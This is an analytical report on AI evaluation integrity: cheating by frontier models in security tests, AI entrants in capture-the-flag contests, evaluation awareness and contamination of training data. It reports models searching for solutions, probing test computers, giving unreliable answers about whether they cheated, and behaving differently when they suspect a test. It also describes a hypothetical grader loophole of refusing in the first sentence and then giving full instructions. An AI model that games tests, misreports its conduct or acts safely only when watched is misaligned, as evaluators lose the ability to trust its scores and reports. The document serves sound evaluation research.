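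The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation when it tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks with set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. It also found that asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable, which is a problem for organisers who hope to rely on declarations written by agents.

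### Security contests with AI entrants

Organisers of ordinary security contests have already had to decide what to do about AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes how capture-the-flag organisers responded in the 2025–26 season. It draws on the researchers' own experience as players, public discussions and only three interviews, so it is better evidence of what organisers tried than of how well it worked.

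Some organisers didn't realise how good the models had become. The organisers of a beginners' contest told the researchers that they needed no AI policy because language models weren't much help. The researchers afterwards ran an agent that solved 20 of the contest's puzzles in under ten minutes. At another contest, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 puzzles. The three that AI didn't solve were an eight-gigabyte puzzle that the organisers had to hand out physically, a game on a real console, and a challenge to trick the organisers in person.

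Bans on AI seem to work best when everyone is in one room. Even then, one competitor at a British final reached an AI feature through a search page on a locked-down laptop, and network monitoring caught it. The organisers of RitzSec, an online contest, allowed limited use of AI but not puzzles solved entirely by AI, and they banned about a hundred teams after the contest. They asked teams in line for prizes to explain their solutions in writing, interviewed the top teams, and looked for invented answers of a kind that people almost never submit. They treated an unusually fast solution only as a reason to look more closely. These checks were careful, but nobody knows how many honest teams they banned or how many rule-breakers they missed.

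Macaulay and colleagues propose combining four measures: separate divisions for teams with and without AI, puzzles that are hard for models, monitoring that leads to human review, and a norm that teams disclose afterwards which tools they used. They haven't tested the combination in a live contest. A separate division also needs its own prizes. KalmarCTF offered none on its no-AI board, and Macaulay and colleagues expect few teams to enter a board like that.

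Their most useful advice is to decide first what the contest is for. The White-Box challenge aims to produce a better algorithm, which is equally valuable whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a red-teaming contest meant to find out what ordinary people can make a chatbot do would measure something else if AI agents wrote the attacks.

Puzzles that defeat AI also don't last, because their designs become training data, as the researchers point out. Once contestants publish their solutions, developers train on them and the next models recognise the idea. Organisers who require written solutions as proof of human work can at least delay this by collecting them privately and publishing them later.

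### What a tested model can learn from a discussion

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, so a public thread about a test can end up in the training data even if the test itself never does. Suppose a hidden test checks whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and contestants spend a month arguing about it on a forum. A model trained on the thread could learn four different things:

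| What the model learns | What somebody wrote in the thread | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The text of question 17 and its official answer | New questions |
| The format | Every reply has to end in "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" | The same questions in another format |
| A loophole | The grader reads only the first sentence | A repaired grader |
| Signs of a test | Every question mentions the invented "Northgate Hospital" | The same questions without that name |

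Learning the format may do no harm, because a model that loses points for leaving out a word isn't less safe, but it makes comparisons with older models unfair. Learning the loophole is worse, because a model could write "I can't help with that", then give full instructions, and still pass. The last row is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that refuses dangerous requests only when they mention Northgate would get a perfect score and be unsafe everywhere else.

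Some experimental work relates to the third row. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces an Anthropic experiment with openly available models. In one version, the models learn about reward hacks from specially written documents before they train on tasks. A few forum threads are a much weaker influence than such documents, so the experiment shows that models could learn reward hacks from public discussion, but not how often they do.

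A model with internet access can also find a discussion during the test. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wasn't supposed to have. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, and some of the models searched for published solutions. On average the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. A strict warning that listed the forbidden behaviour cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after being warned. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own computers.

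### Meta's figures on evaluation awareness

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, gives the figures that seem to connect public discussion with evaluation awareness most directly. Muse Spark is the model behind Meta's AI assistant. Meta used another AI model to read Muse Spark's written reasoning and flag any sign, however ambiguous, that it suspected it was being tested. The report's summary gives a flag rate of 19.8% on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones.

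A later section of the same document gives 17.6% and 1.0%. These figures seem more reliable, because the six public tests in Meta's detailed results average 17.6% and the three internal tests average 0.9%. The gap is large with either pair of figures, but much of it comes from two versions of DeceptionBench, a test of whether a model will deceive. Muse Spark showed suspicion in about 36% of the samples from each version, compared with an average of 8.6% across the other four public tests.

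This doesn't show that debates about rules made Muse Spark suspicious. Meta suggests that the model may have learned from public discussion of the tests, but also that the internal tests may have looked more realistic. The second explanation is quite plausible. One of the internal tests contains a vague request, and a user who makes a vague request looks less like a tester than one who orders the model to lie. Muse Spark also called the situation "a classic 'integrity test'" on a set of programming problems with faulty tests, the same set Vaid's problems came from, but it could have worked that out from the contradiction in the problem.

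Even if training data caused the whole gap, the data responsible could be copies of the test items or the papers that introduced them. Arguments about rules are probably a small part of what people write about a benchmark. A better experiment would train two versions of a small model, include invented forum threads about a fictional test in the training data of only one, and then give both the test.

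Suspicion also matters only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared the samples where Muse Spark showed suspicion with the rest, and found a statistically significant difference in behaviour in 3 of 20 tests. One of the three checks whether a model admits that it can't answer. Muse Spark correctly admitted this in 82% of the samples where it showed suspicion and 57% of the others. But it showed suspicion in only 8.5% of the samples, so its overall score would have been only about two points lower if it had behaved in those samples as it did in the others. On DeceptionBench, where it showed suspicion most often, there was no clear difference. Meta warns that something else about a sample could cause both the suspicion and the better behaviour, and that a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

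### Keeping a discussion away from models

The remedy that inconveniences human readers least is a marker string, a long random code that a publisher puts on a page so that developers can find the page and leave it out of training. It works only if developers look for it, and it fails when somebody quotes the page elsewhere without the code. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carried such a string, but OpenAI still discovered in 2023 that parts of the collection had entered GPT-4's training data. The string is still worth adding because a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on a page that contained it.

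Organisers can also try to keep crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, out of a discussion. They can post a public notice asking AI crawlers to stay away, which doesn't affect readers, but a crawler can ignore it. Requiring a login is more effective, but it keeps out casual readers and makes it harder for archives to save a copy, so outsiders lose part of the evidence for a disputed ruling. A competing agent may have a login anyway. There seems to be no study of whether either method has made a later test more accurate.

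Delayed publication is easier to justify, because a model can't have trained on a thread that appeared after its training data ended. But the delay protects a test only from models trained before publication. If the organisers publish after six months and use the same test for three years, most of the models they test may have seen the thread. A delay therefore works best if it lasts until the organisers retire the test. During the delay, readers can't check rulings, and contestants can't object in time to change the result. Organisers can reduce these problems by publishing each ruling immediately and withholding only the test items that people quoted while debating it.

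Fresh tests restrict human readers' access the least, since the old discussion can stay public. They require more from organisers and make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. There is fairly good evidence that fresh questions help when the problem is memorised answers, as with the programming problems that GPT-4 could solve only if they were old. New questions in the same format don't help with the problems in the other three rows of the table. If the next edition still mentions Northgate Hospital and its grader still reads only the first sentence, a model that learned from the old thread keeps its advantage.
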